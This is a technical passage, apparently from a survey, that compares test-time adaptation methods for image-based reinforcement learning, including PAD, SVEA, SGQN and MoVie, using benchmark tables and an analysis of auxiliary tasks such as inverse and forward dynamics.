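Here Q is a slowly updated copy of the critic, o′ and a′ are the next observation and action, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. If the program augments o′, the critic may have to learn from different targets for the same situation.

SVEA computes the target only from the unaltered next image. It then trains the critic to match that one target from both the current image and an augmented copy of it:

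L = ½(Q(o, a) − y)² + ½(Q(aug(o), a) − y)²

In SVEA, the part of the network that chooses actions learns only from unaltered images, but it becomes more robust because it shares an encoder with the critic. In tests with six common augmentations, SVEA learned faster than DrQ, an earlier augmentation method, in 27 of 30 cases. On DMControl-GB, it had the best score in 12 of 15 comparisons against methods including PAD. It also required less computing than PAD because it has no auxiliary task.

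Bertoin and colleagues introduced another such method, saliency-guided Q-networks (SGQN), in 2022. SGQN measures how strongly each pixel affects the critic's estimate and adds a loss that makes the critic rely on the most important pixels. For the walker, these should be pixels on the legs and torso, not in the background. Like SVEA, SGQN does this before deployment and then runs with fixed weights.

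*Self-Consistent Model-based Adaptation for Visual Reinforcement Learning* includes PAD and both augmentation methods in a comparison on five tasks: the two walker tasks, cartpole swing-up, ball in cup and finger spin. The average returns were:

| Change | PAD | SVEA | SGQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard video backgrounds | 159 | 468 | 748 |
| Random colours | 652 | 895 | 839 |
| Moving camera | 703 | – | 815 |
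| A quarter of the image covered | 140 | – | 276 |

The gap is widest on hard video backgrounds, where PAD, even with its updates, scores lower on average than a policy that receives no images. The blind policies that Hansen and colleagues trained averaged 182 on the same five tasks in the original scene, and they would presumably score about the same in front of a video because they can't see the background. They beat PAD on every task except finger spin.

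A second comparison uses scores that all come from one research group, Yoneda and colleagues, and one benchmark. With full-intensity backgrounds, SVEA policies without any adaptation averaged 450 over the nine tasks, compared with 279 for PAD. The benefit of augmentation depended on its form. Small shifts do little to prepare an encoder for a completely different background, and DrQ-v2, which trains on slightly shifted images, averaged only 226, about the same as the unadapted SAC policy.

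### Problems with these comparisons

PAD probably does worse than SVEA and SGQN on large background changes, but the size of the gap is less certain than the published scores suggest. The colour scores in *Self-Consistent Model-based Adaptation for Visual Reinforcement Learning* appear to come from the original PAD paper, since all five averages and four of the five standard deviations are identical. The fifth standard deviation is 74 instead of 47, which looks like a typo. The later paper states that it reuses published baseline scores when the test settings match and otherwise reruns the baselines.

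As a result, PAD's row combines scores based on very different amounts of data. The colour scores come from policies trained for 500,000 steps and adapted within a single episode. In the new experiments, policies using the adaptation methods were trained for a million steps and then adapted for 100,000 more, or 400,000 on the hard videos. Most of the new averages also cover three training runs instead of the original ten. The longer adaptation should have helped PAD if its updates kept improving the policy, but it also gave the encoder more time to drift.

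The paper also doesn't report scores for PAD's policy without updates in these scenes, so it is unclear whether PAD improved a very poor policy on hard videos or damaged a slightly better one. It is also unclear how much adaptation contributed to the moving-camera score of 703, since the unadapted policy might already have handled much of the movement.

The paper's own method is also hard to compare directly with PAD, because it adapts a policy built on Dreamer, an algorithm that learns a predictive model of the environment, whereas PAD used SAC. A difference between their scores reflects the base policy as well as the adaptation.

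Another difference is that SVEA and SGQN blended their training images with photographs from a large collection of scenes, while PAD's policies trained only on images from the simulator. The test videos of real places look much more like those photographs than like the simulator's plain background, so this training partly prepared SVEA's and SGQN's policies for the test.

On the easier video backgrounds, Wang and colleagues list average scores over the same five tasks for SODA, Hansen and Wang's augmentation method, of 583 without the photographs and 810 with them. PAD scored 660. In this test, the choice of training images mattered more than whether the policy adapted after deployment. An engineer who has suitable photographs would lose little by using them, but if only one method is trained with them, a comparison does not isolate the benefit of adaptation.

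### Navigation with a damaged camera

The most detailed independent test of PAD is in *RobustNav* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021), which trained agents to navigate simulated apartments. Each agent had a colour camera, sensors for its position and direction, and the coordinates of its goal. It could move forward 25 centimetres, turn left or right by 30 degrees, or declare that it had arrived. An attempt succeeded if the agent stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal.

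After about 75 million frames of training, the agents completed 1,100 test episodes in new apartments. The researchers also degraded the camera images by halving the field of view, blurring the picture, cracking the lens, or spattering it with simulated dirt and water. They gave each adaptation method about 166,000 steps without rewards in the new conditions, then measured its success rate.

The researchers tested PAD with both inverse dynamics, which they call action prediction, and rotation prediction. The table also includes agents trained with image augmentation (crops, shifts and colour changes) and agents fine-tuned with rewards for the same number of steps.

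| Agent | Clean | Narrow view | Blur | Cracked lens | Spatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.8% | 42.5% | 75.9% | 82.1% | 33.6% |
| Action prediction, no updates | 98.5% | 45.7% | 83.4% | 72.7% | 20.4% |
| Action prediction, with updates | 37.3% | 32.9% | 41.0% | 57.9% | 14.2% |
| Rotation prediction, no updates | 98.7% | 45.0% | 32.2% | 67.1% | 23.5% |
| Rotation prediction, with updates | 94.6% | 50.6% | 79.2% | 60.4% | 61.1% |
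| Image augmentation | 98.5% | 71.7% | 81.3% | 88.4% | 23.9% |
| Fine-tuning with rewards | – | 72.9% | 97.2% | 96.5% | 91.8% |

Updates with action prediction lowered the success rate in every column. The drop was largest with clean images, from 98.5% to 37.3%. Hansen and colleagues had seen almost no harm from PAD in unchanged scenes on DeepMind Control, but their inverse dynamics updates failed badly in CRLMaze, which, like the navigation task, has only a few discrete actions. The navigation agents also adapted for far longer than one episode, so small errors had more time to accumulate.

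Rotation prediction worked better, although some of its apparent gains came from recovering performance lost in joint training. With blurred images, the updates raised success from 32.2% to 79.2%. An agent trained without any auxiliary task achieved 75.9% under the same blur, so joint training and updates together gained only about three percentage points. With a cracked lens, the updates lowered success further. Across all four kinds of image damage, success averaged 58.5% with ordinary training, 62.8% with rotation prediction and updates, and 66.3% with image augmentation.

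Spatter provides the strongest evidence for adaptation in these experiments. Ordinary training gave a success rate of 33.6%, which rotation updates raised to 61.1% and augmentation lowered to 23.9%. Crops, shifts and colour changes do not resemble dirt on a lens, and training with them may have made the agent more dependent on details that the dirt covers. An adaptation method can respond to damage that nobody anticipated, as long as its auxiliary task still provides a useful gradient.

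Fine-tuning with rewards for the same number of steps averaged 89.6% over the four kinds of damage. For blur, cracks and spatter, the images still contained most of what the agent needed, and the network could learn to use it. PAD's weak results on these three come largely from its training signal. But narrowing the field of view removes parts of the scene from the image, and even agents fine-tuned with rewards reached only 72.9%.

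### Delay and unpredictability

In their conference slides, Wang, Lian and Yu also object that test-time adaptation causes long delays and more unpredictable behaviour. Their own method cleans up the camera image with a network trained beforehand, whose weights stay fixed during use.

PAD adapts with a delay because each update takes time to compute and correcting the encoder takes many updates. Its first actions therefore come from a policy that is still poorly adapted. This matters little for a walker that can get up after a fall, but better features later don't help a robot that drops a glass in its first second. Faster processors shorten the computation for each update, but the robot must still take the same number of actions to collect enough data.

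The unpredictability of adaptation is harder to measure. Engineers can test a fixed policy on thousands of images and know that the same network will run on the robot, but an adapting policy's weights change after every step, depending on the images it encounters. With a working camera, the navigation agents succeeded in 98.5% of tests without updates and in 37.3% of the same tests with updates.

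A fixed policy can also be unpredictable in a new scene. In Yoneda and colleagues' background tests, unadapted SVEA policies averaged 391 on finger spin with a standard deviation of 467, so some runs scored very well while others failed almost completely. Testing the policies in familiar scenes would not have revealed which runs would fail. The two approaches can also be combined. Yoneda and colleagues applied their adaptation method to the SVEA policies and raised the average return on all nine tasks, which suggests that adaptation can still help a policy after robust training.

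## Which auxiliary task to use

When Chattopadhyay and colleagues adapted their navigation agents, action prediction lowered success in every test, while rotation prediction sometimes raised it. On DeepMind Control, action prediction is the better choice. The update rule is similar in both cases, so the difference probably comes from what each auxiliary task requires of the encoder and how well that fits the control problem.

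### What the encoder has to keep

Hansen and colleagues compared three auxiliary tasks.

| Task | Input | Prediction | What the encoder must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse dynamics | Two consecutive observations | The action taken between them | Whatever the action visibly changes |
| Rotation prediction | One observation, turned by a known angle | The angle | Cues to which way is up |
| Contrastive learning | Two crops of one observation, and crops of others | Which crops belong together | Whatever distinguishes one observation from another |

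To infer the force at a walker's knee, an inverse dynamics model needs the knee's angle before and after the action, but not the video behind the walker. Rotation prediction, which PAD took from Sun and colleagues, is less closely connected to control. If the floor is visible at the bottom of the image, the encoder may be able to identify the rotation from the floor alone, without representing the knee. *Loss is its own Reward* (2016), an early study of self-supervision in reinforcement learning, warned that training on observations alone may be insufficient because a policy acts across transitions.

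The contrastive task comes from CURL, a method that Laskin, Srinivas and Abbeel published in 2020. The program takes two random crops of the same observation and encodes both. It then scores how similar the first crop's features q are to the features k of each candidate crop, only one of which, k₊, comes from the same observation:

L = −log [ exp(s(q, k₊)) / Σ exp(s(q, k)) ]

Here s is the similarity score, and the sum runs over all candidates. With 32 equally scored candidates, the loss is 3.47. It approaches zero as the matching crop's score rises above the others.

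A contrastive encoder can use any lasting difference between observations, whether or not it matters for control. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a divided freeway. The encoder would learn different features for every arrangement of cars on the opposite carriageway, although those cars can never reach the driver. A moving video background poses the same problem for a robot.

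### Why constant features solve forward prediction

A forward dynamics model predicts the next features from the current features and the action. This looks like a natural fourth option, since the next observation arrives anyway and supplies the answer. The loss is:

L = (forward(z_t, a_t) − z_{t+1})²

With a forward model, the encoder produces both the input and the prediction target. If the encoder maps every image to the same vector c, and the forward model outputs c whatever the action, the loss is zero. *Latent Representation Prediction Networks* (2020) points out that such features are optimal for predictability but useless for planning, which requires telling states apart. Hansen and colleagues note the same trivial solution.

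Training can also drift towards this solution gradually. If the encoder shrinks every feature to a tenth of its size and the forward model adjusts to match, the squared error falls to a hundredth of its previous value, even though the predictions are no better.

In inverse dynamics, the prediction target is the recorded action, which the encoder cannot change. If the features are constant, the auxiliary head gets the same input every time and can only make one constant prediction. When the actions are −1 and +1 equally often, the best constant prediction is 0, which gives a mean squared error of 1. The encoder has to distinguish at least some states to do better.

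This protection depends on the actions being varied. If a robot always drives straight ahead, an inverse dynamics model could predict its actions perfectly from constant features. The protection is also weaker during deployment than in training, because all 32 examples in a PAD batch have the same action, so a head that ignored its input and output the latest action would fit that batch perfectly.

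Several techniques make forward prediction usable. One is to compute the target z_{t+1} with a slowly updated copy of the encoder and send no gradient through it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-style overview, says this provably prevents collapse, at least for linear encoders, and *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) gives such a proof. *Latent Representation Prediction Networks* instead adds a constraint or a second loss, such as reconstructing the image, that constant features cannot satisfy. Another option is to keep the forward model frozen during deployment. *VANE* (Ji, Xia and colleagues, 2026) returns to predicting the future in this way. It adapts vision-language-action models by predicting future visual features, and keeps an update only if later observations support it.

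### Nine control tasks under new colours

Hansen and colleagues tested PAD with three auxiliary tasks on nine DeepMind Control tasks with randomized colours. Updates with inverse dynamics raised the return on all nine, contrastive updates on more than half, and rotation updates on four, about what one would expect if rotation had no consistent effect.

Inverse dynamics did not give the highest score in every environment. On Reacher, the adapted policy scored 378 with CURL and 214 with inverse dynamics. A contrastive encoder is more likely to represent the position of Reacher's target, which helps distinguish observations from different episodes. However, the auxiliary task also shapes the policy during training, so the 164-point gap does not measure the effect of the test-time updates alone.

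Results from ordinary training also suggest that the best task depends on the environment. In *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2022) trained many self-supervised losses jointly with reinforcement learning, and no single loss was best in all their environments. They also ran an evolutionary search for the best combination of losses, but the combination it found did not meaningfully outperform methods that used only carefully designed image augmentation.

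### The maze where inverse dynamics failed

The ranking reversed in CRLMaze, a three-dimensional maze from Lomonaco and colleagues. Hansen and colleagues trained agents in one version of the maze and tested them in four others, with new textures on the walls, floor or ceiling, or with new lighting. Rotation updates improved the score in all four, raising it from −84 to 312 under the new lighting.

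Inverse dynamics updates made the agent worse in all four. Under the new lighting, the score fell from 239 to −460. In the original maze, where there was nothing to adapt to, it fell from 585 to −416. A random agent scores about −870, so the updates there removed more than two thirds of the trained agent's lead over random behaviour. On DeepMind Control, by contrast, the updates did almost no harm in unchanged scenes.

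These changes are far larger than the standard error of 145 on the unadapted agent's score with new walls. The advantage of rotation prediction is less clear. The agent adapted with rotation prediction scored 312 under the new lighting, while the agent trained with inverse dynamics scored 239 without any updates. A gap of 73 points means little on this benchmark, so much of the gain from rotation updates may have made up for a weaker starting policy.

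Hansen and colleagues argue that different control problems suit different auxiliary tasks. Inverse dynamics fits motor control, where actions move a body that the camera can see. Navigation depends more on understanding the scene, which rotation prediction trains more directly.

That could explain why inverse dynamics didn't help in the maze, but it doesn't explain why the updates ruined a working agent in its own training maze. The auxiliary head had learned to predict actions from those same images, so its errors and gradients should have been small. The learning rate was also a tenth of the training rate. The adapted agent scored similarly in the original maze (−416) and under new lighting (−460), which suggests that the updates themselves caused the damage and the visual change contributed little.

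One possible cause is that the same label repeats across updates. An agent in a maze may go forward many times in a row, and each of those updates trains the network on 32 examples labelled "forward". The network can reduce its loss by favouring that answer whatever the images contain. In rotation prediction, the program chooses the angles and can include all four in every batch. On DeepMind Control, the forces vary continuously, so the same label seldom repeats exactly. Training on batches of stored transitions that include different moves would test whether this matters.

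Another possibility is that the encoder stopped distinguishing columns, which earn 100 points, from lanterns, which lose 200 points. Turning left shifts both across the picture in the same way, so the agent can recognize a left turn without telling them apart. An agent that touched both equally often would lose an average of 50 points per object. There is no direct evidence for either explanation, and the maze differs from the control tasks in its actions, viewpoint and reinforcement-learning algorithm. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) names reliable self-supervision as a condition for avoiding harmful drift in such updates. The maze result shows that success on one family of tasks does not establish that reliability.

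### What inverse dynamics can leave out

In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) studied mathematically which objectives can leave out information needed for control. They call a representation sufficient if it gives two states the same features only when the best action is the same in both. Their stricter definition requires every action to have the same expected future reward in both states. An objective is sufficient if every representation that maximizes it is sufficient.

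They write inverse and forward prediction as:

J_inverse = H(A | Z) − H(A | Z, Z′)

J_forward = H(Z′) − H(Z′ | Z, A)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and Z and Z′ are the features before and after the action A. The inverse objective measures how much the next features reveal about the action. The forward objective measures how much the current features and action reveal about the next features. Its first term, which has no counterpart in the squared-error loss above, also rules out the trivial solution, because constant features have no entropy and score zero.

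Rakelly and colleagues proved that the forward objective is sufficient for every reward function and that the inverse objective is not. In their counterexample, action 0 leads to the reward in one state and action 1 leads to it in another. An encoder can give both states identical features and still achieve the best possible inverse score, because the next state always identifies the action. A policy that uses these features cannot distinguish the two states, and it earned half the optimal return. Adding reward prediction does not fix this if the immediate reward is the same in both states, since they differ only in what comes next.

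Rakelly and colleagues tested the theory on a game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. They trained encoders on 50,000 transitions from random play, then froze them and trained policies on the features. With the inverse dynamics encoder, the policy learned more slowly and reached a lower return. A separate network trained to predict the fruit's position from the features made large errors. The player moves the paddle but not the fruit, so the fruit's position doesn't help to infer the action. They compare this to a self-driving car that fails to represent the colour of a traffic light.

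Forward prediction avoids this problem, but the representation it learns keeps all predictable information, including a looping video on a screen behind the robot. Its theoretical advantage also assumes unlimited data and perfectly trained models.

### A goal marker that never moves

A small invented example shows how the same gap can affect a policy after deployment. An arm moves along a line. Its tip is at x, a goal marker is at g, and the arm should bring its tip to the marker. The encoder multiplies the two positions by the weights u and v:

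z = (ux, vg)

The control head outputs a = vg − ux. The inverse model predicts that the action equals the change in the first feature, so the auxiliary loss is:

L = (u(x′ − x) − a)²

As in PAD, the recorded action a is a fixed label. The marker's weight v appears nowhere else in the loss, so ∂L/∂v = 0 for any v. Suppose u = 1, the tip is at 1 and the marker is at 3. With v = 1, the action is 2 and the tip lands on the marker. With v = 0, the action is −1 and the tip lands at 0. The inverse model predicts both actions perfectly.

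The loss therefore does not remove the marker from the features, but it cannot restore it either. This matters because real encoders use the same weights for many parts of an image. Suppose that a single weight w now multiplies both positions, and that a change in the arm's appearance halves its reading to 0.5x while the marker's stays at 3. With w = 1, the tip moves gradually towards 6, where half its position equals the marker's reading. Inverse dynamics updates raise w to 2, which corrects the arm's feature but doubles the marker's to 6. The auxiliary loss is then zero, but the tip still goes to 6, now in a single move, and ends up three units beyond the marker.

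Unlike in this example, training on real data may encourage the encoder to keep information about the marker. A trained arm usually moves towards the marker, so the marker's position helps predict the action when the two images leave the action unclear. This encouragement is weak if the arm's movement is easy to see.

### Predicting actions from further apart

Inverse dynamics can also lose information about things the agent controls. Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, divide the state of the world into an endogenous part, which the agent can affect, and an exogenous part, which changes independently of its actions. If the agent is walking through a park, its position on the path is endogenous and the ducks on a nearby pond are exogenous. One-step inverse dynamics can ignore the ducks, but Efroni and colleagues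 showed that it may also fail to distinguish between different positions of the agent.

Lamb and colleagues illustrate this with six states in a ring, where the agent moves one state forward or back. If the encoder labels states 1 and 4 as A, 2 and 5 as B, and 3 and 6 as C, then a move from A to B is always forward and a move from B to A is always back. The same holds for the other pairs of labels, so a one-step model makes no errors with only three labels. Yet a policy that uses these labels cannot distinguish state 1 from state 4.

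Their method, AC-State, predicts the first action on the way to an observation k steps later:

L = −log p(a_t | z_t, z_{t+k}, k)

It trains on many values of k and compresses the features so that they keep only the information needed for these predictions. If the agent can also stay where it is, the example shows why longer gaps help. A one-step model still makes no errors, because staying leaves the label unchanged. In two steps from room 2, however, the agent can reach room 4 only by going forward twice, and room 1 only by going back once and staying once, in either order. Knowing which room it reached therefore helps to predict its first action, so merging rooms 1 and 4 increases the loss.

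Lamb and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm with nine possible positions, surrounded by a television, flashing lights and moving toys. They collected 14,000 images over six hours of random movement and measured how accurately the features revealed the arm's position.

| Training task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image reconstruction | 20.8% |
| Contrastive learning | 33.1% |
| One-step inverse dynamics | 86.8% |
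| Multi-step inverse dynamics | 99.8% |

The one-step model ignored the distractions but merged the three positions in the middle row, just as the theory predicts.

In *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024) found that the original guarantee was too broad because the multi-step model can fail in two ways. One is that it may not look far enough ahead. If the agent can get from any state to any other in D steps, Lamb and colleagues expected gaps of up to D steps to be enough, but the correct bound is 2D² + D. For D = 10, that is 210 steps instead of 10.

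The inverse model can also fail when the agent can return to a state only at regular intervals. In one of Levine and colleagues' examples, the agent chooses left or right at a junction, passes through two states on that side and returns to the junction. The number of steps k is enough to work out how far along the agent is, so the features need only record the side. Levine and colleagues add a forward model that predicts the next features. It cannot predict from "left side" alone whether the agent will next be in the second left-hand state or back at the junction, so the encoder has to separate the two left-hand states. The inverse loss prevents the features from becoming constant. They proved that this combination recovers the part of the state that the agent controls, given enough data and a long enough horizon.

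For a robot that pushes a cube, multi-step prediction could be an improvement, because an action now may affect the cube several steps later. But it doesn't help with the goal marker. Lamb and colleagues' features are sufficient for the best behaviour only if the reward doesn't depend on the uncontrolled part of the state, which includes a fixed marker. Their theory also requires training data from a policy that ignores the uncontrolled part, but a deployed arm uses the marker to choose its movements.

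### What joint training puts in first

The encoders in these studies were trained without rewards, but PAD also uses rewards to train its encoder. Earning rewards during joint training requires information about the marker, so the reinforcement-learning loss trains the encoder to represent it before deployment. The inverse dynamics updates then only have to leave that representation mostly intact. On Reacher with new colours, these updates raised the return from 201 to 214 within an episode, so they cannot have erased much of the information about the marker.

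*Robust Robotic Control from Pixels using Contrastive Recurrent State-Space Models* (2021) offers some support for this view of reward. The paper trains a model to predict future observations and tests the effect of also predicting rewards or actions (inverse dynamics). Either addition helped greatly on every task except Reacher, where reward prediction mattered much more than inverse dynamics.

Inverse dynamics also performs better in practice than its worst case suggests. In *Inverse Dynamics Pretraining Learns Good Representations for Multitask Imitation*, Brandfonbrener, Nachum and Bruna (2023) trained encoders on demonstrations of many simulated manipulation and navigation tasks, froze them, and trained a small control head on a few demonstrations of one task. Across six datasets, inverse dynamics was the only method that consistently beat training from scratch. Its features also preserved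 the simulator's true state better than those from forward prediction or contrastive learning. However, the goals in several of these datasets were not visible in the images, so the results don't show whether an encoder would keep a visible marker. They also trained the control head after freezing the encoder, whereas PAD updates the encoder while the head stays fixed.

Bodnar and colleagues tracked how jointly trained features change during adaptation by comparing the features of matching observations from the original and altered scenes. Inverse dynamics updates brought the two sets of features closer together, as PAD is meant to do. But the features of the original images also moved steadily away from their starting values, and the policy's return in the original scene fell. The control head learned from the original features, so the same drift can distort its actions in the new scene.

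Replaying stored transitions limited the damage. On Reacher with altered colours, the policy scored 182 when it learned only from the latest transition and 668 with replay. Both versions used the same inverse dynamics loss, which doesn't directly involve the target, but with replay the policy could still find the target.

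## Adapting the encoder against a frozen model of the dynamics

In Yoneda and colleagues' tests, PAD recovered only about 1% of the return that policies lost when the camera moved. *MoVie* (Yang, Ze and Xu, 2023) was designed for such changes. It trains the encoder on forward prediction instead of inverse dynamics, keeps the forward model fixed, and adds small networks that can shift, stretch and rotate the picture.

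### From training target to supervision

MoVie needs a policy that already contains a forward dynamics model. Yang and colleagues mostly used TD-MPC, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that plans with such a model. TD-MPC encodes the image as 50 numbers, predicts how they would change under many candidate action sequences, and scores each sequence with learned estimates of future reward. It carries out the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. For tasks with a simulated robot hand, Yang and colleagues used MoDem, a version of TD-MPC that also learns from five demonstrations.

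The dynamics model and the reward estimates together play the part of the control head. They give sensible answers only for features like those from training, so the encoder has to produce such features from the new view. Its loss is:

L = ‖forward(encoder(o_t), a_t) − encoder(o_{t+1})‖²

TD-MPC minimizes the same expression during training, when the encoder and the forward model both change and can settle on any features that are easy to predict. After deployment, MoVie changes only the encoder. The frozen forward model still encodes how features should respond to actions, so a prediction error means that the encoder's features no longer fit that model.

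In the brightness example from the account of PAD, an object at position x gives a reading of 0.5x in dim light. The encoder multiplies this reading by w to produce a feature z, and the policy takes the action a = −z. A frozen forward model, trained in normal light, predicts that the next feature will be z + a. If the object starts at x = 2 and w = 1, the feature is 1, the action is −1 and the object stops at 1. The model predicts a next feature of 0, but the encoder produces 0.5. Setting w = 2 removes this error and also moves the object to its target at 0.

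If the forward model can also change, predicting z + ma with an adjustable m, then setting m to 0.5 removes the error with w still at 1. The model now predicts that actions have half their former effect on the features, but the object still stops halfway. Setting both m and w to 0 also removes the error, by making the features constant, which is the trivial solution of forward prediction. With m fixed at 1, constant features leave an error, because the model predicts that every action other than 0 changes them.

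A frozen model can still miss some encoder errors. If a shifted camera adds 1 to every reading in normal light, the features before and after an action are both too high by 1. The model's prediction is still correct, but the policy moves the object to −1. Real dynamics usually differ from place to place (a foot stops at the floor, for example), so a shifted picture should cause at least some prediction errors. Errors in the feature for a motionless goal marker are harder to detect. The model only has to predict that this feature stays the same, which it can do whether or not the feature is correct.

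### Re-sampling the picture

A camera change moves the contents of an image, and convolutional layers are poorly suited to undoing that. Yang and colleagues therefore insert two spatial transformer blocks into the trained encoder at deployment, one before and one after its first convolutional layer.

Each block contains a small network that looks at its input and predicts six numbers. These define an affine transformation, which can shift, scale, rotate and skew a picture:

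x_s = φ₁₁x_t + φ₁₂y_t + φ₁₃

y_s = φ₂₁x_t + φ₂₂y_t + φ₂₃

For each output position (x_t, y_t), the formula gives the input position (x_s, y_s) that the block copies. When φ₁₁ = φ₂₂ = 1 and the other entries are zero, the image does not change.

In one test, the camera's field of view widens from 45 to 53 degrees, which shrinks everything in the picture to tan(22.5°)/tan(26.5°), or 0.83, of its original size. A block that sets φ₁₁ and φ₂₂ to 0.83 and the other four numbers to 0 enlarges the centre of the picture to its original size. An affine transformation can therefore undo this change almost perfectly. It can only approximate the effect of moving the camera, because moving the camera shifts near objects more than distant ones and reveals surfaces that were hidden.

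The first block handles each video frame separately, so it can correct frames differently when the camera moves between them. The second transforms the output of the first convolutional layer. In tests on the running cheetah, one block gave most of the benefit when the camera shook, raising the score from 318 to 492. Adding the second helped mainly when the camera was in a new position, raising the score from 260 to 342. A third and fourth block brought no further gain.

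MoVie stores the latest 256 transitions and makes 32 updates after every action, each on a random batch of 32 transitions. A walker episode therefore includes 16,000 updates, compared with about 250 for PAD. The learning rate is 0.00001 for the new blocks and 0.0000001 for the original encoder, or 0.000001 on one of the robot arms, so most of the adaptation probably happens in the blocks. Adapting over 20 episodes takes about an hour on one graphics card, although MoVie usually converges within a few episodes.

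### Eighteen tasks and four camera changes

Yang and colleagues ran tests on 11 DeepMind Control tasks, four tasks with a simulated xArm robot arm, and three with the Adroit robot hand. They trained each policy with one fixed camera, then moved the camera to a new position, moved it back and forth along a path, shook it at random, or widened its field of view. Each score is an average over three seeds with 20 episodes each, including the episodes in which the encoder was still adapting. DeepMind Control scores are returns, and the others are success rates.

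| Camera change | DMControl, frozen | DMControl, MoVie | xArm, frozen | xArm, MoVie | Adroit, frozen | Adroit, MoVie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New position | 396 | 623 | 16% | 46% | 8% | 34% |
| Moving | 606 | 674 | 20% | 42% | 15% | 45% |
| Shaking | 442 | 558 | 42% | 45% | 30% | 63% |
| Wider view | 527 | 771 | 34% | 75% | 31% | 68% |
| Average | 493 | 656 | 28% | 52% | 21% | 53% |

With the training camera, the policies averaged 852 on DeepMind Control, 87% on xArm and 74% on Adroit. MoVie thus recovered 45% of the lost performance on DeepMind Control, 41% on xArm and 60% on Adroit. PAD recovered about a sixth of the lost performance in its first tests with new colours, though it had only one episode to adapt.

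MoVie's gains vary widely by task. Door opening accounts for more than three quarters of the improvement on Adroit, since the frozen policy almost never opened the door and MoVie succeeded in 66% to 83% of attempts. The published door scores for the new camera position and the moving camera are identical, including standard deviations, so one of them may be a copying error. On xArm with a new camera position, success at reaching rose from 3% to 95%, while pushing rose only from 46% to 48% and peg insertion from 5% to 6%.

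Of the 72 combinations of task and camera change, MoVie raised the score in 63 and lowered it in eight. Half of the losses were on walker tasks. With a shaking camera, adaptation lowered the score on the walker's standing task from 835 to 688. None of the losses came from the wider view, the change that an affine transformation fits best.

Camera shaking makes forward prediction difficult because the next image depends partly on a random jump of the camera, which no dynamics model can predict from the action. When Yang and colleagues adapted the encoder without spatial transformer blocks, shaking was the only condition in which the average DeepMind Control return fell, from 442 to 348. With the blocks, the return rose to 558, presumably because they can realign individual frames. On xArm, however, even the full method gained only three percentage points. According to the listed settings,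 the shaking on xArm was drawn from a distribution ten times as wide as in the other domains, within the same limits of seven centimetres. If this is not a misprint, the xArm camera jumped much further on a typical step.

### Freezing matters more than the direction of prediction

To test whether freezing the forward model helps, Yang and colleagues also ran a version that updates it along with the encoder. Another baseline replaces forward prediction with inverse dynamics, keeps the spatial transformer blocks, and updates the inverse model too. The table gives scores for five tasks, averaged over the four camera changes.

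| Task | No adaptation | MoVie (forward model frozen) | Forward model updated | Inverse model updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger spin | 385 | 747 | 211 | 302 |
| Cup catch | 876 | 960 | 553 | 865 |
| Cheetah run | 209 | 434 | 411 | 209 |
| xArm push | 57% | 64% | 53% | 59% |
| xArm hammer | 12% | 32% | 6% | 14% |

Updating the forward model made the policy perform worse than no adaptation on four of the five tasks. On finger spin with a shaking camera, the score fell to 1.5. On the cheetah task, though, the updated model did almost as well as the frozen one, and slightly better with a wider view.

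Over all 18 tasks, the inverse-dynamics baseline lowered the average DeepMind Control return by 13%, from 493 to 427, raised xArm success from 28% to 32%, and left Adroit success at 21%. MoVie's forward model is frozen and the baseline's inverse model is not, so these results don't establish that forward prediction is the better auxiliary task for camera changes. When both models were free to change, inverse dynamics did better on four of the five tasks. Yang and colleagues did not test a frozen inverse model, which would make a fairer comparison.

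The baseline may also lack the joint training that PAD requires before deployment. Yang and colleagues trained all their policies with the default settings of TD-MPC and MoDem. Their appendix describes fine-tuning the inverse model only at test time and does not mention joint training. The encoder may therefore never have learned features suited to inverse dynamics, which would make poor results unsurprising.

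The MoVie paper tests PAD itself on two tasks. On cup catch, PAD averaged 838 over the four camera changes, against 960 for MoVie. On finger spin, PAD's four scores average 268 (the paper prints 216), against 747 for MoVie. PAD's policy was already weaker on finger spin with the training camera, scoring 710 where TD-MPC scored 985. The comparison does not include PAD's scores without updates, so it does not show whether the updates helped.

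PIE-G, a policy with fixed weights that builds on a pre-trained image encoder, came close to MoVie on one of these tasks. It averaged 704 on finger spin and 860 on cup catch. Under a shaking camera, it scored 552 on finger spin, while MoVie averaged 284 with a standard deviation of 474.

### Colours, videos and covered images

MoVie's advantage does not extend to other visual changes. *Self-Consistent Model-based Adaptation for Visual Reinforcement Learning* compares it with PAD on five DeepMind Control tasks. Under random colours, MoVie scored 38 on walker walk and 121 on walker stand, while PAD scored 468 and 797. MoVie's walker walk score was also lower than the 235 that Hansen and colleagues' blind walker scored on that task.

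A likely reason is that spatial transformer blocks move pixels without recolouring them, so any correction for colour has to come from the original encoder weights, which MoVie changes extremely slowly. The task matters too, since MoVie still scored 652 on finger spin under random colours. The paper gives no scores for the unadapted TD-MPC policies in these scenes, so weaknesses in the starting policy may partly explain the low scores.

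The paper also introduces a method that uses a frozen dynamics model but leaves the whole policy unchanged, including the encoder. It trains a denoising network to turn each cluttered image into a clean-looking one before the policy receives it. The supervision comes from a world model, a network that learned in the clean scene to predict images from earlier images and actions. One loss compares the denoised images with the world model's reconstructions of them. Another loss requires a second network to recover the cluttered image from the denoised one, which stops the denoiser from outputting plausible images unrelated to the actual scene.

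These losses leave an ambiguity. If two clean images occur equally often after the same actions, a denoiser could swap them every time and its output would still have the right statistics. The paper proves that unpaired images alone cannot rule out such swaps. The main version of the method uses rewards, which can help because they may differ between the two images. The table gives average returns with and without rewards.

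| Change | MoVie | PAD | Denoiser, no rewards | Denoiser, with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard video backgrounds | 58 | 159 | 317 | 841 |
| Random colours | 196 | 652 | 646 | 906 |
| Moving camera | 713 | 703 | 451 | 861 |
| A quarter of the image covered | 66 | 140 | 312 | 895 |

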